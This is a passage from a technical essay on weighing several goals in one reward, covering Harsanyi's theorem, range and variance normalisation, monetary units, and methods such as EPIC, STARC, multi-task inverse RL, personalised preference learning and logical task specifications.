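Each person has the same chances in both, so the planner must value the two tosses equally. The first is worth x/2. To value the second, let w be the planner's value for a banana for Ann with a coconut for Bob, and v the value of the reverse. If an apple has utility a for Ann, giving her an apple and Bob a coconut is worth a·w. In the same way, if a strawberry has utility s for Bob, giving it to him and a coconut to Ann is worth s·v. Half of each adds up to x/2, so

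x = a·w + s·v

Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine w and v. Applying the formula to two bananas gives w + v = 1, but w = 0.5 and w = 0.9 both satisfy every condition of the theorem. If the planner has one banana and one coconut to hand out, who gets the banana depends on w.

A weight also has no meaning apart from the utility function it multiplies. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the planner's ranking unchanged. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) describes this dependence as one of Amartya Sen's main objections to treating the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. Sen and John Weymark also objected to the choice of utilities. For example, the square of Ann's expected utility ranks gambles in the same order as her expected utility, but the planner's ranking is no longer given by a weighted sum when utilities are squared.

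The theorem gives a reason to combine a robot's goals in a weighted sum. If the robot ranks gambles consistently and follows any ranking that all its goals share, it will behave as though it were maximising such a sum. The weights, which set the exchange rate between the goals, have to come from outside the theorem.

### Giving every goal the same range

Range normalisation gives the best option for each goal a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. In the four-option example, the scores for both goals already run from 0 to 1, so k is 1 and the robot chooses B, which scores 1.1 points to A's 1.

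Karni and Weymark make the best case for this rule. They measure how strongly someone prefers one gamble to another against that person's best and worst outcomes. If Ann values an apple as much as a 40 per cent chance of her best outcome, with her worst outcome otherwise, and a strawberry as much as a 70 per cent chance, she prefers the strawberry with strength 0.3. Karni and Weymark then add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. If Ann prefers p to q exactly as strongly as Bob prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent, the planner should be indifferent too. The two preferences cancel out only if Ann and Bob have equal weights. The planner therefore adds up the range-normalised utilities.

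This measure removes the freedom in Harsanyi's weights by fixing in advance what counts as an equally strong preference. Karni and Weymark say that this is a normative judgement, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. They also call their own arguments for the measure contentious.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the most damaging counterexample in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The paper is mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but the same mathematics applies here. In the example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and whose best is ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that forbids lying absolutely and makes few other distinctions. A murderer is at her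 door, and she can save her family by lying.

Suppose Sophie's family counts as four happy lives. On the utilitarian theory, whose range is 20 billion lives, saving them is worth 0.0000000002 of the range. On the absolutist theory, lying loses the entire range. Even after each figure is multiplied by her confidence in the theory, the loss from lying is about 50 million times the gain, so Sophie must tell the truth. The absolutist theory dominates because it places nearly every option at one end of its range or the other, while the utilitarian range includes outcomes that Sophie will never face. Goal 2 in the four-option example also places its options in two clusters.

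Range normalisation also fails the stability requirement. Suppose we add an option E that scores 0 on goal 1 and −0.2 on goal 2. E is worse than D, so no sensible robot would choose it. But adding E widens the range of goal 2 from 1 point to 1.2, which raises k to 1.2 and makes the robot switch from B to A.

Changes in the environment have a similar effect. At a discount factor of 0.69, a charger eight steps away is worth less than a sixth as much as one three steps away. But if there is only one charger and staying put scores 0, range normalisation assigns a score of 1 to reaching the charger from either distance. The robot would then give up as much of its other goals to reach the distant charger as to reach the near one.

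### Giving every goal the same spread

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend dividing each goal's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of spread that takes every option into account. This is called variance normalisation because it gives every goal's scores the same variance. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.42 for goal 1 and 0.50 for goal 2. The totals become 2.38 for A and 2.24 for B, so the robot now chooses A.

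Other rules equalise other statistics. The next table applies six of them to the same scores.

| Quantity made equal | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | B |
| Best minus mean | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.69 | B |
| Mean minus worst | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.82 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.19 | A |
| Average difference between two options | 0.52 | 0.67 | 1.29 | A |
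| Average distance from the median | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.82 | A |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the rules based on best minus mean and mean minus worst because these rules treat goals with mirror-image scores differently. If one goal has a few disastrous options and the other, with the scores reversed, has a few wonderful ones, neither seems to deserve more influence, but each rule favours one of them.

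Their case for variance rests on "equal say", the principle that goals with equal weight should have equal influence on decisions. A goal that gives every option the same score is indifferent and has no influence. If each goal is a point with one coordinate per option, one can measure its influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent goal. With four options, this distance is twice the standard deviation of the goal's scores. The distance is 0.84 for goal 1 and 1 for goal 2, and making the two equal requires equal variances.

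The argument depends on how one measures distance. Measuring by the largest difference on any single option leads to range normalisation, and adding up the absolute differences leads to the rule based on the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice, but they give another argument for equal variances. It considers how much a tiny increase in a goal's weight improves the outcome by that goal's own standard. Under assumptions that express ignorance about the options and the other goals, this improvement is the same for every goal only if their variances are equal.

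In the four-option example, variance normalisation is no more stable than range normalisation. If D becomes unavailable, k falls from 1.19 to 1.05 and the robot switches from A to B, even though it would not have chosen D. The robot also switches to B if D stays but A is listed twice, perhaps because the planner's software counts two identical routes separately. In that case, k falls to 1.03. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes indifference to such clones among the properties by which to judge a normalisation.

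Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have a remedy. They distinguish narrow methods, which normalise afresh for each decision, from broad methods, which use one normalisation for all the decisions that an agent might face. They prove that every narrow statistical method can lead to circular choices. With only two options, any such method sees only which of the two each goal favours. Suppose three goals have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and rank three options as follows:

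- weight 0.4: C, then B, then A
- weight 0.3: A, then C, then B
- weight 0.3: B, then A, then C

The agent chooses B over A with a weight of 0.7 in favour, C over B with 0.7, and A over C with 0.6.

A broad method avoids the circle, and removing D from one decision no longer matters. It also allows some decisions to have higher stakes for one goal than for another. However, it needs a probability distribution over every set of options the agent could face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the agent's beliefs before it has any evidence. For a robot, somebody has to choose a distribution over environments, and two engineers who expect different buildings will get different exchange rates from the same pair of rewards.

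A collaborator on this research writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the research failed "in a certain sense". The collaborator also notes that any normalisation that respects unanimity and does not let one goal dictate will depend on irrelevant options and be vulnerable to lying about one's utilities.

A deeper objection to every rule of this kind is that it gives trivial goals as much say as serious ones. If a household robot has one goal of folding napkins neatly and another of not scalding guests, equal range or equal variance would give both goals the same weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The reply is convincing for a robot's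 goals, because the fairness that makes equal treatment a reasonable default between people doesn't apply to goals.

### Pricing everything in money

A reference good avoids these statistical problems because its unit does not depend on which options are available. If engineers express every reward in minutes of delay or in dollars, they can remove option D or move a charger without changing the unit.

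*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests money as a common unit of reward for self-driving cars. A car has to weigh progress, comfort, fuel, collisions and obedience to the law, which are not measured in the same unit. Even the consequences of breaking the law have no single unit, since they can include fines and time in court or prison. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the weights by trial and error.

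Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. Of the nine published reward functions they could evaluate this way, seven scored the crash higher. For the other two, they used the same kind of gamble as in the fruit example to calculate how rare crashes must be for driving to score higher than staying parked. Under the stricter of the two, driving still scores higher when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

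Knox and colleagues propose defining a drive's utility as the expected change in net profit across everyone it affects. Outcomes without a market price would get one from what people are willing to pay for them. Some of these prices already exist, such as the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation uses to value small reductions in the risk of death and set at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a trip is worth 20 dollars to the passenger and the only danger is a fatal crash, the car should stay parked unless it can complete about 580,000 trips per death. Engineers can check and dispute such a figure much more easily than a collision penalty of −100. Knox and colleagues present the idea as a direction to explore and do not build the full utility function.

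The main difficulty is that a dollar is not worth the same to everyone. Suppose a wealthy passenger would pay 50 dollars to arrive ten minutes earlier, and a poor pedestrian would pay 5 dollars to avoid waiting ten minutes in the rain. A car that adds up willingness to pay would make the pedestrian wait, even if the wait is much worse for the pedestrian than the delay is for the passenger. A regulator could set one price per minute for everyone, but the shared unit would then come from the regulator's decision, not from what people are willing to pay.

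Money can also be an unreliable unit for a single person, because adding the same sum to two options can reverse the person's preference between them. Someone with 20 dollars may prefer the bus to a taxi, but prefer the taxi if they have 1,000 dollars more whichever they choose.

### A common unit defined by a change

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalise the idea of a reference good. Their paper, dated August 2026, replaces the physical good with any family of changes φₜ to the state of the world, where t is the amount of change. The changes have to add up properly, so that making a change of size t and then one of size t′ is the same as making a change of size t + t′. A family of changes is a unit for the utility function u if

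u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible amount t. Utilities are comparable between people if the same family is a unit for all of them.

Adding t dollars is such a family, and it is a unit for anyone whose utility equals dollars plus a term that depends only on other goods. Multiplying everything a person consumes by eᵗ is another. The definition excludes the bus-and-taxi reversal because it requires that making the same change to two states not alter which one someone prefers.

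Caradonna and Raines prove that every utility function has a unit of this kind, so the definition rules out very little for one person. Two utility functions for the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by an added constant. Choosing a unit therefore fixes the utility function except for its zero point. The definition rules out more when there are several people, because a common unit has to raise everyone's utility at the same rate. If at some state no change would benefit everybody, no choice of utility functions gives them a common unit.

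When utilities share a common unit, a planner may compare gains and losses measured in that unit, but not absolute levels. Suppose the planner must also respect unanimity, treat everyone alike and rank any two states without regard to others. These three conditions are versions of those Kenneth Arrow used in his work on collective choice. The only rule that meets all these requirements is to add up the utilities.

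The paper then applies this result to people with expected utility preferences over gambles with money prizes. Three well-known methods turn out to differ only in the unit that they implicitly use:

| Method | Change that serves as the unit | What the planner adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's weighted sum | Moving probability between prizes in some fixed way that everyone likes | Expected utilities, with weights that depend on the change |
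| Relative utilitarianism | Moving probability from the worst prize to the best | Range-normalised expected utilities |
| Nash social welfare | Multiplying the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor | Logarithms of expected utility above the worst prize |

The Nash method adds the logarithms of utilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the utilities, so it also needs a zero point. The worst prize is used as that zero. If preferences in the group are varied enough, the only other common units are combinations of the changes in the table. Caradonna and Raines take this as a partial answer to Sen and Weymark, because most transformations of utility, including squaring, have no common unit.

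In the four-option example, the choice of unit changes which option wins. If the unit is a shift of probability from D to an even mix of A and C, the expected score on each goal rises by 0.5, so k is 1, as under range normalisation, and B wins. If the mix is instead 45.7 per cent A and 54.3 per cent C, the expected score rises by 0.457 on goal 1 and 0.543 on goal 2. One goal-1 point is then worth 1.19 goal-2 points, as under variance normalisation, and A wins. Both shifts are common units in Caradonna and Raines's sense. Harsanyi's weights are undetermined because there are many such shifts and nothing in the goals favours one mix over another.

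Their result on money concerns money-metric utility, which expresses a person's situation as the income they would need, at fixed reference prices, to be equally well off. Economists often add these amounts across households. Caradonna and Raines construct an example with two goods, both priced at 1, and three households:

| | Income | Share spent on good 1 | Loss per 1 per cent of budget, money-metric | Loss per 1 per cent of budget, common unit |
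|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.0111 | 0.01 |
| Household 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.0133 | 0.01 |
| Household 3 | 2 | 80% | 0.0333 | 0.01 |

Two tax reforms bring in the same revenue, one by raising the price of good 1 and the other by raising the price of good 2. If the common unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, households lose 0.65 in total from the tax on good 1 and 0.88 from the tax on good 2, so the planner taxes good 1. If losses are instead measured with money-metric utilities at reference prices of 2 and 1, they are 1.55 and 1.31, so the planner taxes good 2.

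Part of the reason is that the money-metric sum gives the richest household, which buys mostly good 1, about three times the weight of household 1. The reference prices also matter. Both taxes raise the same revenue, so the losses in money would be exactly equal at the actual prices, but they differ at the hypothetical prices used as the reference.

Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum in this example incoherent because the three utilities have no common unit. Such a unit would be a change in consumption that raises each utility at a rate of 1, so it would raise six times the first utility minus nine times the second plus four times the third at a rate of 6 − 9 + 4 = 1. But when each household consumes one unit of each good, no small change in consumption affects this combination, so a common unit cannot exist.

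This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make rewards comparable by converting them to dollars. But it does not show that taxing good 1 is right, because that conclusion rests on a substantial ethical assumption that a 1 per cent increase in consumption counts equally for rich and poor. The example also concerns one way of measuring welfare in money, so it does not rule out money as a unit for people whose preferences meet the paper's conditions.

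### Can behaviour supply the unit?

Looking for the unit in behaviour has some merit. Caradonna and Raines use only people's preferences between states, which can refute the claim that a given change is a unit for everybody. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective or subjective basis depends on how much is known about the individuals. Karni and Weymark describe another approach, which treats the planner's own choices as evidence. If a planner is indifferent to a change that brings Ann a gain and Bob a loss, the ratio of their weights follows.

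Each of these sources has a limit. The planner's choices reveal how the planner compares Ann with Bob, and another planner may compare them differently. Preferences can rule out some units, but Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that several often remain and that choosing between them takes further economic or ethical considerations. Karni and Weymark go further, arguing that only a normative claim can justify using utilities derived from gambles to compare people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave open whether a normalisation describes a real comparison, corrects it for the sake of fairness or imposes a scale where none exists.

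Whether the exchange rate k can be inferred depends on whether anyone has made choices that involve both goals. In the four-option example, separate demonstrations of the two goals are consistent with every positive k. For any such k, shifting probability from D to a suitable mix of A and C gives a common unit, so whoever picks the unit also picks between A and B. If one person is responsible for both goals and chooses A over B after careful thought, that choice is evidence that k is above 1.11 for that person, but not that anyone else should accept the same rate.

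## Methods that put learned rewards on one scale

Researchers often need to compare learned rewards, for instance to check a learned reward against the true one or to train one robot for many users. Several methods put the rewards on one scale. Most work well for their intended purpose, but few were designed to weigh one task against another.

### A distance between two rewards

In a benchmark, an engineer knows the true reward and wants to measure how close the learned reward is to it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't measure this, because shaping and scaling can make equivalent rewards look very different. The usual test is to train a robot on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show how this can mislead. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer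 A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, even though the person prefers B.

Their alternative, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the rewards without training anything. It starts by removing the shaping from each reward R:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state s by Φ(s), it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The potential of the next state cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. All shaped versions of a reward therefore have the same C(R).

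The next step is to draw many transitions from a "coverage distribution" and calculate the correlation ρ between the two results. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between the two results is 0 if they differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

For a reward that depends only on the current tile, removing the shaping leaves γ times the reward of the next tile, minus a constant. We can therefore compare two rewards for the lava grid by correlating their tile values. For example, two rewards might both give 10 for a charger, while one gives −5 for lava and the other gives −50. If one sampled transition in 16 ends on a charger and one in eight ends on lava, the correlation is 0.72 and the distance is 0.37. Multiplying either reward by 100 doesn't change these results. But if the sample contains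 no lava, the distance is 0, even though a robot could take different routes under the two rewards.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much a robot can lose by planning with the wrong reward, even under dynamics that nobody has tested. If a robot plans with R_B when the true reward is R_A, its loss is at most

16·K·‖R_A‖·D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the typical size of the true rewards, and K, which is at least 1, is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the robot makes. At γ = 0.69, even with K = 1, a distance of 0.02 allows a loss about as large as one typical reward, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances. The distance has no unit, but the loss is in the units of R_A, so the practical meaning of a given distance depends on the scale of R_A.

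Their main experiment used a maze in which a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by regression on the true reward values, from comparisons between trajectories, and with two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They then trained new agents on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, and the new agents' returns under the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

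| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
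| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance changed by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions, and it separated the useful rewards from the useless ones in both mazes. On the expert's transitions, Mirage looks as good as the true reward, yet agents trained on it did about as badly as any. Its error is at the remote spot, which the expert never goes near, so the expert's transitions, which are what demonstrations contain, are the worst data for finding it.

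### What equal spread decides

If we shift and scale two sets of numbers so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the root-mean-square difference between them is twice D. EPIC's correlation step therefore applies variance normalisation, with sampled transitions in place of options. Its successor, *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023), makes the division explicit. It removes both shaping and redistribution, divides what remains by its norm (a measure of its overall size) and then measures the distance. STARC distances are defined for particular dynamics, so they can bound the worst-case loss from below as well as from above. EPIC has no lower bound because it is meant to hold for all dynamics, including those under which actions make no difference and nothing can be lost.

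Dividing by the norm is appropriate for checking whether two rewards describe the same task, because the size of a reward is then irrelevant. But if we add the normalised rewards of different tasks, the trade-off between them depends on how often each reward occurs in the sampled transitions. In the lava grid, suppose one reward is 1 for a charger and another is −1 for lava. With the frequencies used above, their standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.33. After division, a charger is worth 4.1 and a lava tile −3.0, so the robot would cross one lava tile to reach a charger, ignoring discounting. If lava occurs in only one sampled transition in 100, a lava tile is worth −10 and the robot stays where it is.

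Lava counts for more in the second case because of how often the sampler encountered it, not because anyone decided it was worse. Giving both rewards the same norm treats the two tasks as equally important, and the coverage distribution then determines how much of one reward offsets a given amount of the other.

### Watching the same task in two environments

More informative demonstrations can reduce the arbitrariness without such a ruling. One way is to watch someone pursue the same goal under different dynamics. Suppose a demonstrator can press a left button, which opens room X, or a right button, which opens room Y. The episode ends in the room with a payoff of x or y. In the noisy-choice model,

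ln(Pr(left) / Pr(right)) = λ·[r(left) − r(right) + γ·(x − y)]

If the demonstrator presses left 80 per cent of the time, the learner cannot tell whether they like the left button or what is in room X. If an electrician then swaps the wires, so that left opens Y and right opens X, the last term changes sign. Suppose the demonstrator now presses left only 40 per cent of the time. The log ratios of left to right presses are then 1.39 before the swap and −0.41 after it. Half their sum, 0.49, is λ times the advantage of the left button over the right one, and half their difference, 0.90, is λγ times the advantage of room X over room Y.

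Changing the discount factor can also work. If the wiring stays the same but the demonstrator learns that the session will often end before the door opens, γ might fall from 0.69 to 0.35. The demonstrator would then press left 72 per cent of the time. The learner could work out the same two numbers from 80 and 72 per cent, but it would need more data because the percentages are closer together.

Cao and colleagues' result for two environments uses the same idea. On the 64-tile grid, one environment leaves 64 numbers undetermined, and a second supplies another 192 equations. If the dynamics differ enough, the combined equations rule out all shaping except adding a constant.

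Extra environments do not determine the reward's unit. Both 0.49 and 0.90 contain the factor λ, as would the result from any further environment. A learner can use extra environments to predict what someone will do after a change in the building, which is the problem that stranded the robot in the lava, but not to weigh that person's task against someone else's.

### A known reward as a measuring rod

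The unit is easier to find if part of the reward is already known. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, assume that each task's reward is the sum of a known part, such as closing a drawer, and an unknown part that all tasks share, which they call the common-sense reward. For a household robot, the shared part might include handling fragile things gently and not wasting electricity. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, it was only a preference for moving at a certain speed or for actions of a certain size.

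Learning the preferred speed from a single task failed. The agent trained alongside the reward moved at the right speed, but the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. A new agent trained on that reward did not reach the right speed, even on the same task. When the demonstrations covered five targets within one task, the reward carried over to new targets, where agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the desired speed. On other tasks they reached only 20 to 50 per cent.

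Demonstrations of several different tasks produced a much better reward. On a task outside the training set, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward. A new agent on that task moved at a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent that had only the known part of the reward. The new agent completed the task 98.9 per cent of the time. The tasks had only the speed preference in common, so the learner could no longer treat behaviour specific to one task as common sense.

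In principle, this set-up also supplies an exchange rate. If an expert gives up some of the known reward to keep to the right speed, the learner can express the value of doing so in points of known reward. But the experts in these experiments kept to the right speed and still completed every task, so they may rarely have had to give up known reward. A correlation would not reveal a wrong exchange rate, because correlation does not depend on scale. The method also assumes that the known rewards use the same unit for every task.

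### Many tasks with one normalisation

When no part of the reward is known, a learner can instead impose the same condition on every task. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) does this for many demonstrators who act in the same environment with different rewards, such as commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. The aim is to predict what each of them will do after a change, such as a train line closing. Each commuter's record covers only a few stations, so the learner has to fill the gaps from other people's records.

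It does so with a small set of shared patterns. For each person i, the learner fits the log ratio between the probability of each action and that of a fixed reference action:

ℓᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ₁·φ₁(s, a) + … + wᵢₖ·φₖ(s, a)

Everyone shares the same patterns φ but has their own weights w, so with k = 4, four numbers describe a person. The learner can then predict someone's behaviour at a station they have never used, if the people who do use it differ enough to reveal all four patterns there. Tran and colleagues checked this by removing observations from the people who contributed most to one pattern in certain states. The error grew mainly in that pattern, and it grew more than when they removed the same number of other observations.

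The fitted behaviour still leaves one free number per state, as in the formula by Cao and colleagues. To remove this freedom, Tran and colleagues assume that every person's true reward satisfies

Σₐ μ(a | s)·rᵢ(s, a) = g(s)

for weights μ and values g that the learner knows and that are the same for all tasks. In the experiments, μ weights all actions equally and g is 0, so the rewards for the available actions average to zero in every state. Exactly one reward per person then fits the behaviour. It is also a linear function of the logarithm of the person's action probabilities, apart from a fixed offset. The learner can therefore convert each of the k patterns into a reward once and mix the results, instead of solving a separate problem for every person. This takes a small liberty with the formula, because it uses the log ratios in place of the log probabilities. In 12 comparisons, the exact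 calculation recovered the rewards better in five, the shortcut did better in five, and two were too close to call.

The experiments used a four-room grid with coloured objects to collect, a simulated motorway, and a simulated service that recommends items to users who tire of a topic. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a task's own demonstrations did not cover, for 128 tasks with 500 recorded decisions each.

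| | Shared patterns | Each task on its own | Tasks sorted into four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Sharing patterns helps most when data are scarce. With 100 decisions per task on the motorway, the correlation was 0.84 with shared patterns and −0.10 without them. At 128 tasks, the method was also four to 13 times as fast as the version that treats each task separately. In another test, the recommender offered each user less and less of their favourite topic. Policies predicted with shared patterns continued to perform well, but with two methods that lacked them, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of time spent in states that the user's data did not cover.

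These results are good for prediction, but they provide little evidence about a common unit. The normalisation cannot set the unit when g is 0, because a reward that averages to zero still averages to zero when multiplied by 100. The unit comes from the usual assumption that every demonstrator has a rationality coefficient of 1. The simulated users in the recommendation experiment chose at a temperature of 0.1, which corresponds to a coefficient of 10. A formula that assumes 1 would inflate all their rewards tenfold without changing the correlation. None of the experiments added two people's rewards together.

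If the normalisation condition is false, the predictions themselves can be wrong. The condition is strong. When rewards depend only on the tile, as in the lava grid, the average over actions is just the tile's reward, so the condition requires that reward to equal g(s) for every task. Two tasks with different tile rewards can't both satisfy it.

For example, suppose a robot can go north onto lava, where it receives a reward of −5, or south onto dry ground, where it receives 0, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.69 and a coefficient of 1, a learner that applies the zero-average condition infers a reward of −1.7 for going north, +1.7 for going south, and 0 for being on lava. These rewards reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. If the lava and dry ground swap places, however, the learned reward still favours going south, because the learner attributed the lava's penalty to the move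 north instead of to the lava. A robot that uses the learned reward then steps onto the lava 97 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent under the true reward.

Tran and colleagues put the true rewards into the normalised form before comparing them with the learned ones, so their experiments measure how well the method works when the condition holds. They leave relaxing the shared normalisation and testing on real behaviour to future work.

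### Preference probabilities in place of rewards

Many language models and some robots learn from people's choices between two options instead of from demonstrations. The noisy-choice model, with λ set to 1, is the usual model of these choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) extends it to people who disagree. Its system uses a few of a user's choices to infer a short list of numbers, z, that summarises what kind of user this is, and then predicts rewards r(s, z) for that kind of user.

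They found that the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different values of z, which made it harder to train one policy for all users and to find the states about which users disagree. They illustrate the cause with a pair of states that could have rewards of 100 and 50 or of 50 and 0 with the same likelihood. The difference is 50 in both cases, so the example shows a change in the zero point, not the scale. The scale can drift because a difference of 5 already gives the preferred option a probability of 99.3 per cent, so the data hardly distinguish it from a difference of 50. In their maze experiment, the simulated users always preferred the state closer to their goal. When answers are this consistent, the scale probably depends on when training stops, as does the size of the penalty for lava that no demonstration touches.

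Their remedy is to replace the reward of a state by the average probability that the user prefers it to another state s_B drawn from the data:

r′(s, z) = E[Pr(s preferred to s_B | z)]

These scores are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1 for every user. In the maze, policies trained on them reached the user's goal more often than policies trained on the raw rewards. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean worked very badly, which is not surprising, because the mean can be close to zero or negative when the zero point is arbitrary. In a robot-arm task, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as using the probabilities.

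In the paper's most striking result, the system predicted 75 per cent of choices correctly and a standard reward model 50 per cent, on one set of language-model responses with two types of user. The gain comes from recognising the type of user, not from rescaling rewards, which would not change which of two responses the model predicts a user will prefer.

The probabilities also distort preferences in a way that ordinary scaling does not. Suppose a user's rewards for three states are 0, 5 and 1,000. Comparing each state with the other two gives scores of 0.003, 0.497 and 1, so the step from 5 to 1,000 counts about as much as the step from 0 to 5. Under the original rewards, an even gamble between the worst and the best state is worth 500, a hundred times as much as the middle state. Under the scores, the gamble and the middle state are almost equal, and a gamble with slightly worse odds would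 score below the middle state. For a consistent user, a score is little more than the share of sampled states that rank lower, so it also depends on which states are in the data.

The scores also do not make users fully equal. If one user's rewards for three states are 0, 1 and 2, that user's scores run from 0.19 to 0.81. If another user's rewards are 0, 10 and 20, the scores run from almost 0 to almost 1, so the more decisive user still has the wider range. Poddar and colleagues did not need to decide whether this is fair, because their policies serve one user at a time.

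### Adding the logarithms of probabilities

Developers who train a language model with several reward models at once, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, do have to combine the scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose transforming each reward before adding it:

u = ln σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

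Here r_ref is the reward of a reference response. In the noisy-choice model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the new response to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the new response is preferred to the reference in every judgement, so it behaves like a logical "and".

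Suppose response A scores +6 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while response B scores +1 on both, with rewards measured relative to the reference. The raw totals are 3 and 2, so A ranks higher. After the transformation, the totals are −3.05 and −0.63, which correspond to probabilities of 5 and 53 per cent, so B ranks higher. Extra helpfulness cannot make up for A's low harmlessness score, because a transformed reward can never rise above 0.

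The reference response therefore largely takes the place of an exchange rate, and someone has to choose it. The transformation also does not adjust for the scale of each reward model. This hardly matters for responses well above the reference on both counts, since both terms are close to 0. Far below the reference, however, ln σ(x) is almost equal to x, so the method is nearly the same as adding raw rewards. Suppose response C scores −4 and −8, and response D scores −8 and −5. The totals are about −12 and −13, so C is better. If the people who judged harmlessness had held the same opinions of both responses but been twice as consistent, the second reward model would have learned differences twice as large. The totals would then be about −20 and −18, and D would be better.

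## Tasks as sets of acceptable behaviour

If each task only sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, two tasks can be combined with a logical "and", so a robot given both should produce a trace that is acceptable for both. Nobody has to decide how much success at one task makes up for failure at the other. This is the core of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' case for learning specifications instead of rewards.

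### Combining tasks without weights

Since specifications are sets of traces, the ordinary operations on sets also combine them. Each operation has an equivalent for φ, the 1-or-0 reward of a trace:

| Combined task | Acceptable traces | Reward of a trace |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Those in both sets | min(φ_A, φ_B) |
| A or B | Those in at least one set | max(φ_A, φ_B) |
| not A | Those outside A | 1 − φ_A |
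| if A then B | Those outside A, together with those in B | max(1 − φ_A, φ_B) |

None of these formulas contains a weight. The conditional in the last row accepts every trace in which its condition never arises. The drying rule, for example, accepts a robot that stays out of the water, and it also accepts a robot that never charges. To require charging, one has to join the drying rule to the charging rule with "and".

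To express rules about the order of events, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add three operators from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. "Historically a" means that a has held at every step so far, "once a" means that a has held at one step or more, and "a since b" means that a has held at every step since b last held. The drying rule becomes "historically, if the robot is on yellow and has once been on blue, then it has not been on blue since it was last on brown." Because the formula refers to past steps, the description of a state doesn't need to include whether the robot is wet.

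A hypothetical example shows the benefit of leaving out the weights. Suppose a robot can take a careful route around the lava, take a short cut through it, or stay where it is. On the careful route, it has a 40 per cent chance of slipping into the lava and never reaching the charger.

| | Chance of charging | Chance of avoiding lava | Chance of doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 60% | 60% | 60% |
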